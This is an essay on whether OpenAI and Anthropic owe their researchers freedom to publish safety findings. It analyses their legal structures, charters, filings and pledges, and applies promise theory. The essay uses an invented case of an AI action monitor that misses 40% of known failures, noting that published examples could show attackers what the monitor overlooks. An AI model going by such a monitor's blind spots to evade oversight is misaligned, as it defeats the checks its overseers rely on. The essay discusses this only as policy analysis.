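# Public-benefit missions as a source of publication duties for AI developers

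## The companies, their legal forms and the claim that they owe publication

The claim is that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duty to let their researchers publish safety findings, because both companies say that they exist to benefit humanity and both have said that they will do safety research and share it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American developers of large AI models. Both have built their stated purpose into their legal structure as well as their publicity. A safety finding is a research result about the risks, failures or safeguards of an AI system, such as how often a model deceives its users or how easily someone can prompt it to ignore its restrictions.

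The claim would be weak if made about an ordinary software company, because an employer normally owns its employees' research and decides what to do with it. In the United States, the copyright in a paper that an employee writes as part of the job belongs to the employer from the start, unless the two have agreed otherwise in writing. Patent rights initially belong to the inventor, but technology companies routinely have their staff sign them over. Neither right covers a bare finding, since copyright protects wording but not facts. Companies keep findings private mostly through the confidentiality agreements that researchers sign when they join. Trade secret law also protects information that is valuable because rivals lack it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

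In practice, managers can read a draft, ask for cuts, delay it for a year or refuse to release it, and they seldom owe the researcher a reason. Whistleblower laws make some exceptions, but chiefly for reports to officials, not conference papers. Academics by custom choose what they publish, and a researcher who leaves a university for a company usually knows they are giving up that freedom. Anyone who claims that OpenAI and Anthropic owe publication therefore has to show that these companies gave up some of the control that other employers keep.

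### How the two companies stand today

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 it has consisted of a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the two bodies share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. This control does not depend on the size of the Foundation's shareholding. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Under the terms in the Delaware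 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), only the nonprofit can appoint directors, so Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) treats ownership as control when it states that the nonprofit had ceded 74% control. The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can halt the release of a model. OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on an exchange. In June 2026 the company announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then ruled out a listing in 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it is now expected in the first half of 2027.

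Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Two groups elect its board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds special stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders divide the rest of that vote, however many shares they buy, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. In October 2026, the trust had four of its five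 trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

Altman gave a reason for accepting such governance arrangements in an interview that Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. He said that OpenAI needs to be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest, and publishing an unwelcome safety finding would be such a decision. But these arrangements affect the publication of a research paper only indirectly. A trustee at Anthropic who disliked a refusal to publish could vote to change the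 directors, but that would be a drastic response. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

A finding can reach a company's overseers without being disclosed outside the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its trustees have a broad power to request information from the company, with exceptions such as confidential customer data. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee receives whatever safety information the Group's directors receive.

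### A test case

In an invented example, a company sells a model that carries out tasks on its customers' computers. A second system, the monitor, reads the record of the model's actions and flags dangerous ones. One of the company's researchers collects 500 known failures, runs the monitor on them and finds that it misses 200, or 40%. The researcher writes a paper with the miss rate, the method and some examples. The company refuses to allow its publication and keeps selling the model.

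Why the company refuses makes a large difference, so the case comes in three variants:

- **Embarrassment.** The figure would look bad in the press, and customers would start asking what they had paid for.
- **Attackers.** The examples show which kinds of action the monitor overlooks, and someone who wanted to misuse the model could copy them.
- **Trade secret.** The paper explains how the monitor works, and rivals could take over a design that cost the company a good deal to develop.

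If the company is worried about attackers or a trade secret, the problem is mainly in the details. It could publish the monitor's 40% miss rate and leave out the examples or the design, and customers would still learn most of what they need to know. Some danger would remain, because an attacker could infer from the miss rate alone that the monitor is worth probing. If the company is worried about embarrassment, it wants to withhold the miss rate itself, so leaving out other details won't help.

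Refusals to publish will often mix these motives, and a company embarrassed by a result has a strong incentive to cite the risk from attackers instead. Outsiders cannot easily check which reason is the true one, because the evidence is in the unpublished paper.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A company might have a duty to do safety research, to disclose what the research finds, to let its researchers publish, and not to mislead. People often confuse these duties, usually by drawing a conclusion about publishing from a statement about research.

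The company in the test case has done the research. If it had never funded the study, it would have no results to withhold, but it might still have failed in a duty, because a developer that promises to investigate its safeguards and doesn't has broken its promise, regardless of any duty to publish.

The duty to disclose requires the company to make the finding known by whatever route it chooses, such as a line in the model's safety documentation or a notice to customers. The researcher could stay silent. The duty to permit publication requires the company not to stop its own people from publishing, and a company could meet this duty without itself saying anything about the monitor. It could also disclose the 40% figure and still block the paper. Outsiders would then have no means of checking how the researcher arrived at the figure or knowing what other figures the company had left out.

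The duty not to mislead is the least demanding duty here and the hardest to dispute. Every company has it, whether or not it has a public-benefit mission, and can usually meet it by saying nothing. But if the company has told customers that the monitor catches nearly everything, staying silent about the 40% leaves them with a false belief that the company created. The company then has to correct or withdraw the statement, though it can do so without publishing the paper.

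Each of these duties needs different evidence to support it. A pledge to invest in safety research supports the duty to do research, while a pledge to share results supports the duty to disclose. A critic who claims a duty to permit publication needs either a statement about researchers' freedom or an argument that disclosure by the company isn't good enough.

### What kind of duty, and to whom

A legal duty is one that a court or a public authority can enforce. For a court to act, someone must have standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim. A moral duty does not depend on standing, so a company's promise to share its findings may bind it even if nobody can sue over it. A company can also break a legal rule about the form of a filing without wronging anyone in any serious moral sense. The two kinds of duty therefore need separate arguments. If a company's lawyer shows that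 no statute requires publication, that answers the argument for a legal duty but not the argument for a moral one.

The plausible version of the claim is that companies have a pro tanto duty to publish, meaning a real duty that stronger reasons can outweigh. An absolute duty would require a company to publish even a recipe for defeating its own safeguards, and hardly anyone thinks it must do that. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic account of pro tanto duties in 1930, calling them "prima facie" duties, with promise-keeping among his main examples. If I break a promise to meet someone because I stop to help at an accident, I do the right thing, but I still owe an explanation to the person who waited. Similarly, danger from attackers might well outweigh the duty to release the examples, but the company would still owe whatever it could safely publish, such as the bare figure now and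 the full paper once it has repaired the monitor. Embarrassment outweighs very little, while a trade secret falls somewhere between, with its weight depending partly on whether the company, when it spoke of sharing research, said it would hold commercial secrets back.

Philosophers call a duty directed when it is owed to someone in particular, who is wronged by a breach and can usually waive the duty. The duty not to mislead is fairly clearly owed to the people who would otherwise believe something false, namely customers and, at Anthropic since November, also the buyers of its shares. It is less obvious who is owed the duty to permit publication. If the company owes it to the researcher, the researcher may have waived it by signing a confidentiality agreement, but if the company owes it to the public, the researcher cannot waive it on the public's behalf.

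Both missions suggest that a duty to publish would be owed to humanity, but humanity's legal position differs between the two structures. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". An official can therefore act on humanity's behalf, at least toward the Foundation. Anthropic's trust has no beneficiaries in that sense. Morley and colleagues describe it as a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve a purpose instead of to benefit particular people. They name the company and groups of stockholders with large enough holdings over a long enough time as able to enforce it, but not members of the public. Anthropic acknowledged a similar limit in the public benefit corporation itself, which permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not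 make them directly accountable to the public.

### The argument in four premises

However its defenders put it, the case for a duty to permit publication has roughly this form:

1. The company has undertaken something, by its words or by the role it has taken on.
2. The undertaking covers safety findings.
3. Undertakings of that kind bind.
4. The resulting duty reaches researchers' freedom to publish, and does not stop at disclosure by the company.

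The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the claim can be more doubtful than not even when each premise is likely. The fourth is the premise that defenders most often leave unargued.

Defenders differ over how to support premise 3, the claim that such undertakings bind. The promissory argument is that the companies promised to share safety research, and promises bind those who make them. The reliance argument is that the companies led others to act on their statements, for instance by taking a job or trusting a product, and owe those people something whether or not anyone made a promise. The quasi-fiduciary argument is that the companies, by their own account, hold power on humanity's behalf, and so owe it the loyalty and candour that a trustee or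 guardian owes to the person in their care.

What must be true at premise 1 depends on which of these is chosen. A promise needs fairly definite words. Reliance requires only that the company could foresee people acting on what it said, and that they did. A quasi-fiduciary duty depends on the role a company has assumed. A broad declaration about benefiting humanity may be good evidence of such a duty, though it makes a poor promise because it names no particular act. A specific sentence about sharing safety research is strong evidence of a promise but rather weak evidence that the company has become anyone's trustee.

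## What OpenAI and Anthropic have said about publishing safety research

The words that OpenAI and Anthropic have used about sharing research run from quite definite to little more than friendly. There are at least five ways in which a company might speak about publishing:

- "We will publish our safety research" has the form of a promise. If the company doesn't publish, it has broken its word.
- "We intend to publish it" is a statement of intention. It is true if the company means it at the time, and a later change of plan does not make it a lie.
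- "We expect to publish more of it" is a forecast, which can turn out wrong but which nobody can break.
- "We exist to make AI safe" is a purpose. It bears on every decision the company takes without naming any single act.
- "We want to be open about it" is an aspiration, and the company would have to behave quite secretively before anyone could call it false.

The verb doesn't always show whether a sentence is a promise or a prediction, since "will" can introduce either. Even a sentence worded as a promise may not be binding, because people disagree about whether a company can bind itself to the public at large. But the wording still shows what the company would have to do, and for whom, if it were bound.

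### OpenAI's founding documents

OpenAI signed its certificate of incorporation on December 8, 2015, and later attached it to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general. Under the certificate, the nonprofit is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Will seek to" commits OpenAI to an effort at most, and "when applicable" lets it decide when the effort is due. The clause also covers only technology. Someone could open-source the monitor in the test case by releasing its code for anyone to use, but a count of the monitor's misses is not technology in the ordinary sense.

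Three days later, OpenAI (2015) went further when it introduced itself to the public. It said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The passage now on OpenAI's website is the original, since Fortune (2015) quoted the same words that day.

This passage is the closest OpenAI has come to addressing a researcher's own freedom to publish. A company can't strongly encourage its staff to publish and also routinely forbid it, so a researcher who joined in 2016 had good reason to expect that a paper on a failing monitor would be published. But OpenAI could still encourage publication in general and refuse a particular paper. The passage also begins with a hope ("We're hoping to grow OpenAI into such an institution") and ties openness to being a nonprofit that builds value for everyone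 rather than for shareholders. It is best read as a small nonprofit laboratory's statement of intention.

OpenAI used firmer language in its 2016 application to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for tax exemption as a charity, which Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes. OpenAI wrote that sharing research with the general public was central to its mission, and that it "will regularly release its research results on its website". The quoted sentence is probably the strongest single piece of support for the claim that OpenAI promised to publish. It names a specific act, has no exception for dangerous findings or trade secrets, and was written to a government agency that was deciding whether to grant OpenAI a valuable exemption.

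But applicants use such a form to describe planned activities, and a charity's plans can change. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who specialises in nonprofits, told the Associated Press that an organisation whose plans change has to report this on its annual returns, and that OpenAI had done so. OpenAI also wrote in the application that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products, which shows how little the document constrained what it did later. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the mission had stayed the same while the way of carrying it out had evolved. So the sentence was mostly a statement of intention, though it was worded as a promise. It also left room to withhold some results, because a laboratory that released nine out of ten would still be releasing results regularly.

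In an early mission document, written when it had a staff of 60, OpenAI stated that it publishes at top machine learning conferences. It was describing its practice and made no commitment about the future.

### Three passages in the Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles for pursuing its mission. The mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A draft summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, combines different kinds of passages when it describes the Charter as a commitment by OpenAI to publish its research, subject to safety and security constraints.

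OpenAI commits to carrying out research on AGI safety and to "driving the broad adoption of such research across the AI community". This is worded as a promise, applies specifically to safety research and has no conditions. It doesn't mention publishing, but other developers can't adopt a method they have never seen, so the commitment almost automatically implies some sharing.

It is less clear how well the passage fits the test case. Other developers could adopt a better way to build monitors, but the finding that one company's monitor misses 40% of failures gives them nothing to adopt, except in the sense that they might drop a similar design. OpenAI could also drive adoption by briefing its competitors' safety teams in private. That would leave out most academics, whom "the AI community" presumably includes, but the passage as written doesn't require a paper.

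In another passage, OpenAI says it is "committed to providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Published papers, free software and technical standards all fit this description. OpenAI mentions publishing only in the next sentence, where it says that the commitment "today" includes publishing "most" of its research. A critic can hold OpenAI to providing public goods of some kind, but cannot infer from its practice in 2018 that these must always include research papers.

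In the rest of that sentence, OpenAI forecasts that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and will make it more important to share safety, policy and standards research. Readers of the Charter therefore had notice before OpenAI began publishing less. Forecasting that sharing this research will become more important is also weaker than forecasting that OpenAI will share more of it.

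However, OpenAI treated safety research differently. When it said in its 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less in general, it added that sharing safety work would matter more. It is hard to see the point of that addition if OpenAI then withheld safety work too. The only reason it gave for publishing less was safety and security concerns. Of the three motives in the test case, that reason covers the worry about attackers but not embarrassment or commercial value. Naming one reason did not rule out others, but a company that cited the Charter to justify refusing a paper would have to point to some danger in publishing it.

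### OpenAI's wording since 2018

Charities state their mission every year on their tax returns. The statement has some legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024. The 2016 statement ended with a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI deleted this wording in the return for 2018, the year of the Charter. In the 2022 return it added the word "safely", so that its mission became to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 return it cut the statement to one sentence, which says that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

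Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability and spotted the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission, takes it as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He adds that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

The deletion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the short sentence on the tax form is the mission as OpenAI had already worded it in its 2018 Charter. Gioino is also wrong that every previous filing contained "safely". The word appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although earlier ones mentioned "safe AI technology". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed on November 17, 2025, still includes the phrase "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's work. That account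 also lists safety research that OpenAI had shared, including two papers on red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

The 2018 deletion matters more for publication because it removed the only words about openness. The 2024 deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" also matters, because an organisation that didn't need revenue would have little reason to suppress a result because customers might dislike it.

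In October 2025 OpenAI made commitments to the California Attorney General, who could hold it to them. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, which gives that document a legal footing it previously lacked. It also requires the Group to issue fully public reports at least once a year that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". However, reports meant to demonstrate progress are unlikely to describe a monitor's failures.

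*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them is about publishing research. Altman writes that OpenAI will work with other companies, governments and society on new risks, and that it needs to keep doing good work on technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Altman also makes one definite promise, that OpenAI "will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Under this promise, if OpenAI withdrew the Charter, it would owe the public an explanation of what had happened to the passages on safety research.

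The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. That month OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda, which opens by describing the company's work as guided by the five new principles and omits the Charter from that description. OpenAI therefore has two published sets of principles, and only the older one covers sharing research. In the agenda, OpenAI also supports state laws that require public reporting on catastrophic-risk evaluations and safety incidents and that protect whistleblowers. OpenAI deserves credit for backing such laws, but its support for rules covering all developers does not commit it to publishing its own findings.

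OpenAI has also made narrower statements about particular projects. When it set up a team in July 2023 to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, it wrote that it planned to share the results broadly. It dissolved the team in May 2024. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for its alignment researchers as "an experiment in sharing our work more frequently and earlier", meant for work that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. The blog is decent evidence that OpenAI lets its safety researchers publish a good deal, including unfinished work, but OpenAI could end it at any time.

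### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic's legal purpose has changed once. Willison (2026) reports that the earliest certificate, from 2021, commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions up to 2024 replace this with "for the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic uses almost the same words in its 2026 registration statement. Neither version mentions research or publication. The 2021 wording may have suited publication slightly better, since sharing knowledge is an obvious route to technological improvement, but the difference is of little importance.

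In a March 2023 essay on its core views about AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish work that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. The essay also considered a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make advanced AI safe. Anthropic wrote that its role would then be to provide as much evidence as possible of the problem and to "sound the alarm". This statement is unusual because it is about publicising bad news. A monitor that misses 40% of known failures would be a small piece of evidence of the problem. But the statement applies only in the pessimistic scenario, and one poor monitor doesn't show that safety techniques in general can't work.

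*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a general statement by Anthropic that it is dedicated to building reliable systems and "generating research about the opportunities and risks of AI". Felstead, a lawyer, counts this and the opening of OpenAI's Charter as public commitments to safe and responsible development, but warns that both are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors. Even as a commitment, Anthropic's statement would support only a duty to do research, since a company can generate research without publishing it.

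Anthropic's firmest statement on publishing is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards a model needs to the dangers it poses. In the October 2024 version, the company committed to releasing key information about the evaluation and deployment of its models, including summaries of its capability and safeguard reports, with sensitive details left out. If those reports relied on the monitor in the test case, it would be hard to argue that a 40% miss rate was not key information. But Anthropic would write the summary, and the researcher's paper could remain unpublished.

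In the same version, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, in a way that could stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about it. A researcher could rely on this to say publicly that the monitor worried them. The promise didn't release anyone from confidentiality, so the researcher would still need the company's permission to publish the figures or the method.

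Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and introduced regular public risk reports, which it can redact. The reports improve the prospects for disclosure in one respect, but the rewrite also showed that Anthropic considers even its firmest published commitments open to revision.

The securities filings of 2026 add little. Anthropic repeats its public benefit purpose and its duty to balance that purpose against other interests on the cover of its prospectus, but does not mention publishing research there. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a further passage stating an aspiration, in which the company "strive[s]" to bring humanity safely into an era of transformative AI. The article also reports far more exact pledges about money: a public benefit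 fund is to receive at least 5% of Anthropic's stock, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of what they own. Outsiders could check whether those pledges had been kept. There is no comparable pledge for research, such as an undertaking to publish a certain share of safety studies or to decide on each draft within 90 days.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to everyone else, and Mowshowitz finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly. This is partly because companies write such filings for people deciding whether to buy shares. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley whom Ortutay interviewed, expects more information to come out now, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust.

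Anthropic has also invited people to send in their hardest questions about AI. In a notice beside the announcement of its draft filing, the company says it is "committing to show our work as we address them". This is worded as a promise to the public, but it covers only the company's answers to those questions. Somebody could use the invitation to ask how often the monitors on Claude fail.

### Pledges made jointly

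In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed voluntary commitments with the White House. They committed to publishing a report with each significant new model, including their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, though they could withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if disclosure would be irresponsible. They also committed to sharing information with one another and with governments, for instance about attempts to get around safeguards, and to giving priority to research on AI's risks to society. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Because the reports accompany new models, developers could wait until the next release to publish a finding about a model already on sale.

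Both companies also joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their safety frameworks, unless transparency would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. These exceptions match the attackers and trade-secret variants of the test case rather closely, but the commitments include no exception for embarrassment.

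Some joint arrangements cover sharing only between companies. Felstead describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, and its voluntary agreement for sharing information between firms. Few details of the agreement are public. Such an agreement might help OpenAI drive the adoption of safety research, as the Charter requires, without the public learning anything.

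### The statements side by side

| Statement | Verb | Addressed to | Content | Conditions | Mentions researchers | Standing in 2026 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI certificate, 2015 | "will seek to" | State of Delaware | Open-source technology | "when applicable" | No | Mission since reworded | Aspiration |
| OpenAI announcement, 2015 | "will be strongly encouraged" | Public | Papers, blog posts, code | None | Yes | Still online | Intention |
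| OpenAI tax-exemption application, 2016 | "will regularly release" | IRS | Research results | None | No | Plans since changed | Intention |
| OpenAI tax return, 2016 | "want to" | IRS, public | Share plans and capabilities | None | No | Dropped in 2018 return | Aspiration |
| Charter on adoption, 2018 | "are committed to" | Public | Broad adoption of safety research | None | No | Online in June | Promise |
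| Charter on public goods, 2018 | "are committed to" | Public | Public goods, then including most research | "today" | No | Online in June | Promise |
| Charter on future publishing, 2018 | "expect" | Public | Less publishing, but sharing safety research matters more | Safety and security concerns | No | Online in June | Forecast |
| OpenAI alignment team, 2023 | "plan to share" | Public | The team's results | None | No | Team dissolved in 2024 | Intention |
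| OpenAI tax return for 2024 | "is to ensure" | IRS, public | AGI benefits all of humanity | None | No | Current mission | Purpose |
| California memorandum, 2025 | "will provide" | Attorney general | Yearly public reports on progress | None | No | In force | Promise |
| OpenAI principles, 2026 | "will be transparent" | Public | Changes to the principles | None | No | Current | Promise |
| Anthropic certificate, since 2021 | "will promote" | State of Delaware | Responsible AI for humanity's benefit | None | No | Reworded once | Purpose |
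| Anthropic core views, 2023 | "sound the alarm" | Public | Evidence that safety is failing | Pessimistic scenario | No | A view from 2023 | Intention |
| Scaling policy on disclosure, 2024 | "will" | Public | Key information on evaluations and safeguards | No sensitive details | No | Policy rewritten in February | Promise |
| Scaling policy on staff, 2024 | "will not" | Employees | No gagging of safety concerns | Covers non-disparagement terms only | Yes, as employees | Policy rewritten in February | Promise |
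| Anthropic prospectus, 2026 | "strive to" | Investors | Safe passage to transformative AI | None | No | Current | Aspiration |
| Anthropic's public questions, 2026 | "committing to" | Public | Show its work in answering | None | No | Current | Promise |
| White House commitments, 2023 | "commit to" | US government, public | Reports on significant new models | Responsible disclosure | No | Until regulation replaces them | Promise |
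| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "provide" | Governments, public | Transparency about safety frameworks | Risk, commercial sensitivity | No | Voluntary | Promise |

None of these statements gives an individual researcher a right to publish. Nearly all of them are about the company, and they refer to "our" research, which the company may choose whether to share. Only OpenAI's 2015 announcement mentions researchers publishing, and it only encourages them to do so. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement agreements protects what employees say about the company, which is valuable to a worried researcher but doesn't cover data and methods.

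### Commitment or policy

On one reading, these texts amount to a commitment to share safety research. OpenAI told the tax authorities that it would release its results, and when it later warned that it would publish less, it said that sharing safety research would become more important. It used the words "we are committed" about the adoption of that research and has kept them online for eight years. Anthropic and OpenAI both later made reporting commitments with governments. The exceptions the companies wrote into these texts mostly concern danger, and far fewer concern commercial secrets. An ordinary reader would conclude that the companies will share what they learn about safety unless they have a good reason not to, which would not include avoiding bad publicity.

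On the other reading, the companies were only describing their policies. Organisations often publish principles, and readers know that they revise them. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus in 2004, and as Ortutay notes, the words were not legally binding. OpenAI presents the Charter as a strategy refined over two years, and it could presumably be refined again. OpenAI also chose to be more exact about another commitment in the Charter, which is to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. It suggested a typical trigger for this, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but attached no trigger, deadline or minimum amount to sharing research.

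The commitment reading is stronger for OpenAI's safety research as a whole. OpenAI would be unlikely to describe a policy it felt free to drop without notice as a commitment to "driving the broad adoption of such research", and the promise's vagueness is more a reason to dispute its scope than its existence. For Anthropic, the case rests more on its narrower promises to report on models and safeguards than on its general statements about research. The policy reading does better for a particular paper, because no passage specifies which findings either company should release, when, or through whom. A company could refuse the paper in the test case and still keep every general promise in the table about sharing research, provided it shared enough of its other work. Routinely refusing such papers would break some of those promises, but outsiders see only the papers that come out and cannot count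 the refusals.

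## The argument from promises

Breaking a promise is wrong on almost any view of ethics. If OpenAI or Anthropic promised to share safety research, critics therefore need no special theory of public-benefit missions to object when either company withholds it. The best material for such an argument is in OpenAI's Charter, and for OpenAI it runs like this:

1. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to share its safety research.
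2. It made this promise to someone who was able to accept it.
3. A company can bind itself by promising, and the promise outlasts changes in its leaders and legal form.
4. The promise is definite enough that refusing the paper in the test case would break it.
5. Nobody with the power to release OpenAI from the promise has done so.

If the argument succeeds, OpenAI has a pro tanto duty to let the researcher publish. Its strongest claim is that a company can make promises, and its weakest is that blocking one paper would break this particular promise. A critic of Anthropic would have to start instead from the commitment in its 2024 scaling policy to release key information about its models.

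### What makes an utterance a promise

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz saw promising as a power people have over their own duties. In his view, a person who promises communicates an intention to take on an obligation by that very act of communication, and gives the listener a right to its performance. Watson (2010), in *Promises, reasons, and normative powers*, follows Raz and calls promises exercises of "normative powers", meaning powers to create or cancel requirements at will. Telling a friend that you plan to come to dinner only reports your plan, but promising to come creates a duty you didn't have before, and you both understand that you meant to create it.

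David Owens has a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), he thinks the power serves a common desire for authority over what someone else does. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and I may want that right for its own sake, not only because it helps me plan my evening.

Whether OpenAI exercised such a power depends partly on what it meant by "committed". *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* (Liberman 2019) distinguishes two senses of the word. A person committed to social justice cares about it and works for it, while other commitments are a matter of what someone ought to do, whether they care or not. "We are committed to providing public goods" could describe only what OpenAI cares about. But OpenAI introduces the whole list of principles in the Charter with "we commit to the following principles",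 and people normally say "we commit to" when they are binding themselves.

Owens's account is harder for the critic to use, because under it the Charter is an awkward promise at best. It's hard to believe that the Charter's drafters meant to give every reader of a web page the authority to demand a paper from OpenAI, or to excuse it from publishing one.

T. M. Scanlon focuses on the listener instead. In a passage that van Roojen quotes in *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, Scanlon proposes that "I promise to be there at ten o'clock" has the same effect as "I will be there at ten o'clock. Trust me." In Scanlon's view, not turning up is wrong because the speaker knowingly gave the listener an assurance that the listener wanted. He calls this rule Principle F. It can apply even when nobody has made a promise, so a critic who uses it doesn't have to settle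 what "committed" meant.

### Principle F and the sentence on public goods

Under Principle F, if six conditions all hold, one party (A) must do a certain thing (x) unless the other party (B) consents to x not being done or there is some special justification. Here, A is OpenAI, and B is an academic who works on AI safety and read the Charter in 2018. The test case is OpenAI's commitment to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI".

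1. *A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect x, unless B consents to A's not doing it.* Nobody compelled OpenAI to write a charter, and a reader would naturally come away expecting public goods of some kind. The same reader would not expect OpenAI to go on publishing most of its research, because OpenAI forecast the opposite in the next sentence.
2. *A knows that B wants to be assured of this.* OpenAI wrote that it had refined its strategy with feedback from people outside the company, so it knew that some outsiders cared what it would commit to. It couldn't assume this of everybody. A security specialist who feared that openness would help attackers presumably wanted OpenAI to publish less.
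3. *A aims to give the assurance and has good reason to believe that it has done so.* OpenAI said that the Charter would guide it in acting in humanity's best interests throughout AGI's development, which is difficult to explain except as reassurance. Its record of publishing also gave it some reason to think that readers would believe it.
4. *B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.* An attentive reader would recognise a published list of commitments as an attempt to reassure.
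5. *A intends B to know this, and knows that B does.* OpenAI did not know who B was. It could know only that the Charter would have readers of B's kind, and the condition holds only if such general knowledge is enough.
6. *B knows that A has this knowledge and intent.* B can work out that a company publishing a charter expects its readers to understand why. Here too, B knows what OpenAI thinks about readers in general, and nothing about what it thinks of B.

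If general knowledge of the audience is enough, OpenAI owes the readers who wanted the assurance and believed it public goods of some kind, though not necessarily papers. The Charter's passage on driving the broad adoption of safety research meets the conditions about equally well, and it is more useful to a critic because it is specifically about safety research.

Principle F may imply obligations that people do not have. In *Limited Assurance*, Lewinsohn (2021) describes a teenager, Jacob, whose father is losing sleep worrying that he will enlist in a war. Jacob reassures him by explaining that he objects to how the country is fighting, gets shin splints, and has fallen in love and plans to go to university with his partner. The relationship ends, the other reasons lose their force, and Jacob decides to enlist. He seems to have met every condition of Principle F, but he never promised to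 stay at home, and Lewinsohn argues that he does not owe it to his father to do so.

OpenAI's forecast that sharing safety research would become more important is rather like Jacob's speech, since it gives people reason to expect something without promising it. The phrase "We are committed to" is closer to a promise. A critic who wants to avoid Lewinsohn's objection should therefore base the argument on the two commitments and use the forecast only as evidence of what those commitments cover.

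Some philosophers object that Scanlon's theory is circular. B is supposed to feel confident because A has a duty, but A has the duty only if B is already confident. Van Roojen replies that the confidence and the duty can arise together. The puzzle matters little for the Charter, because OpenAI was already publishing most of its research in 2018, which gave readers an independent reason for confidence.

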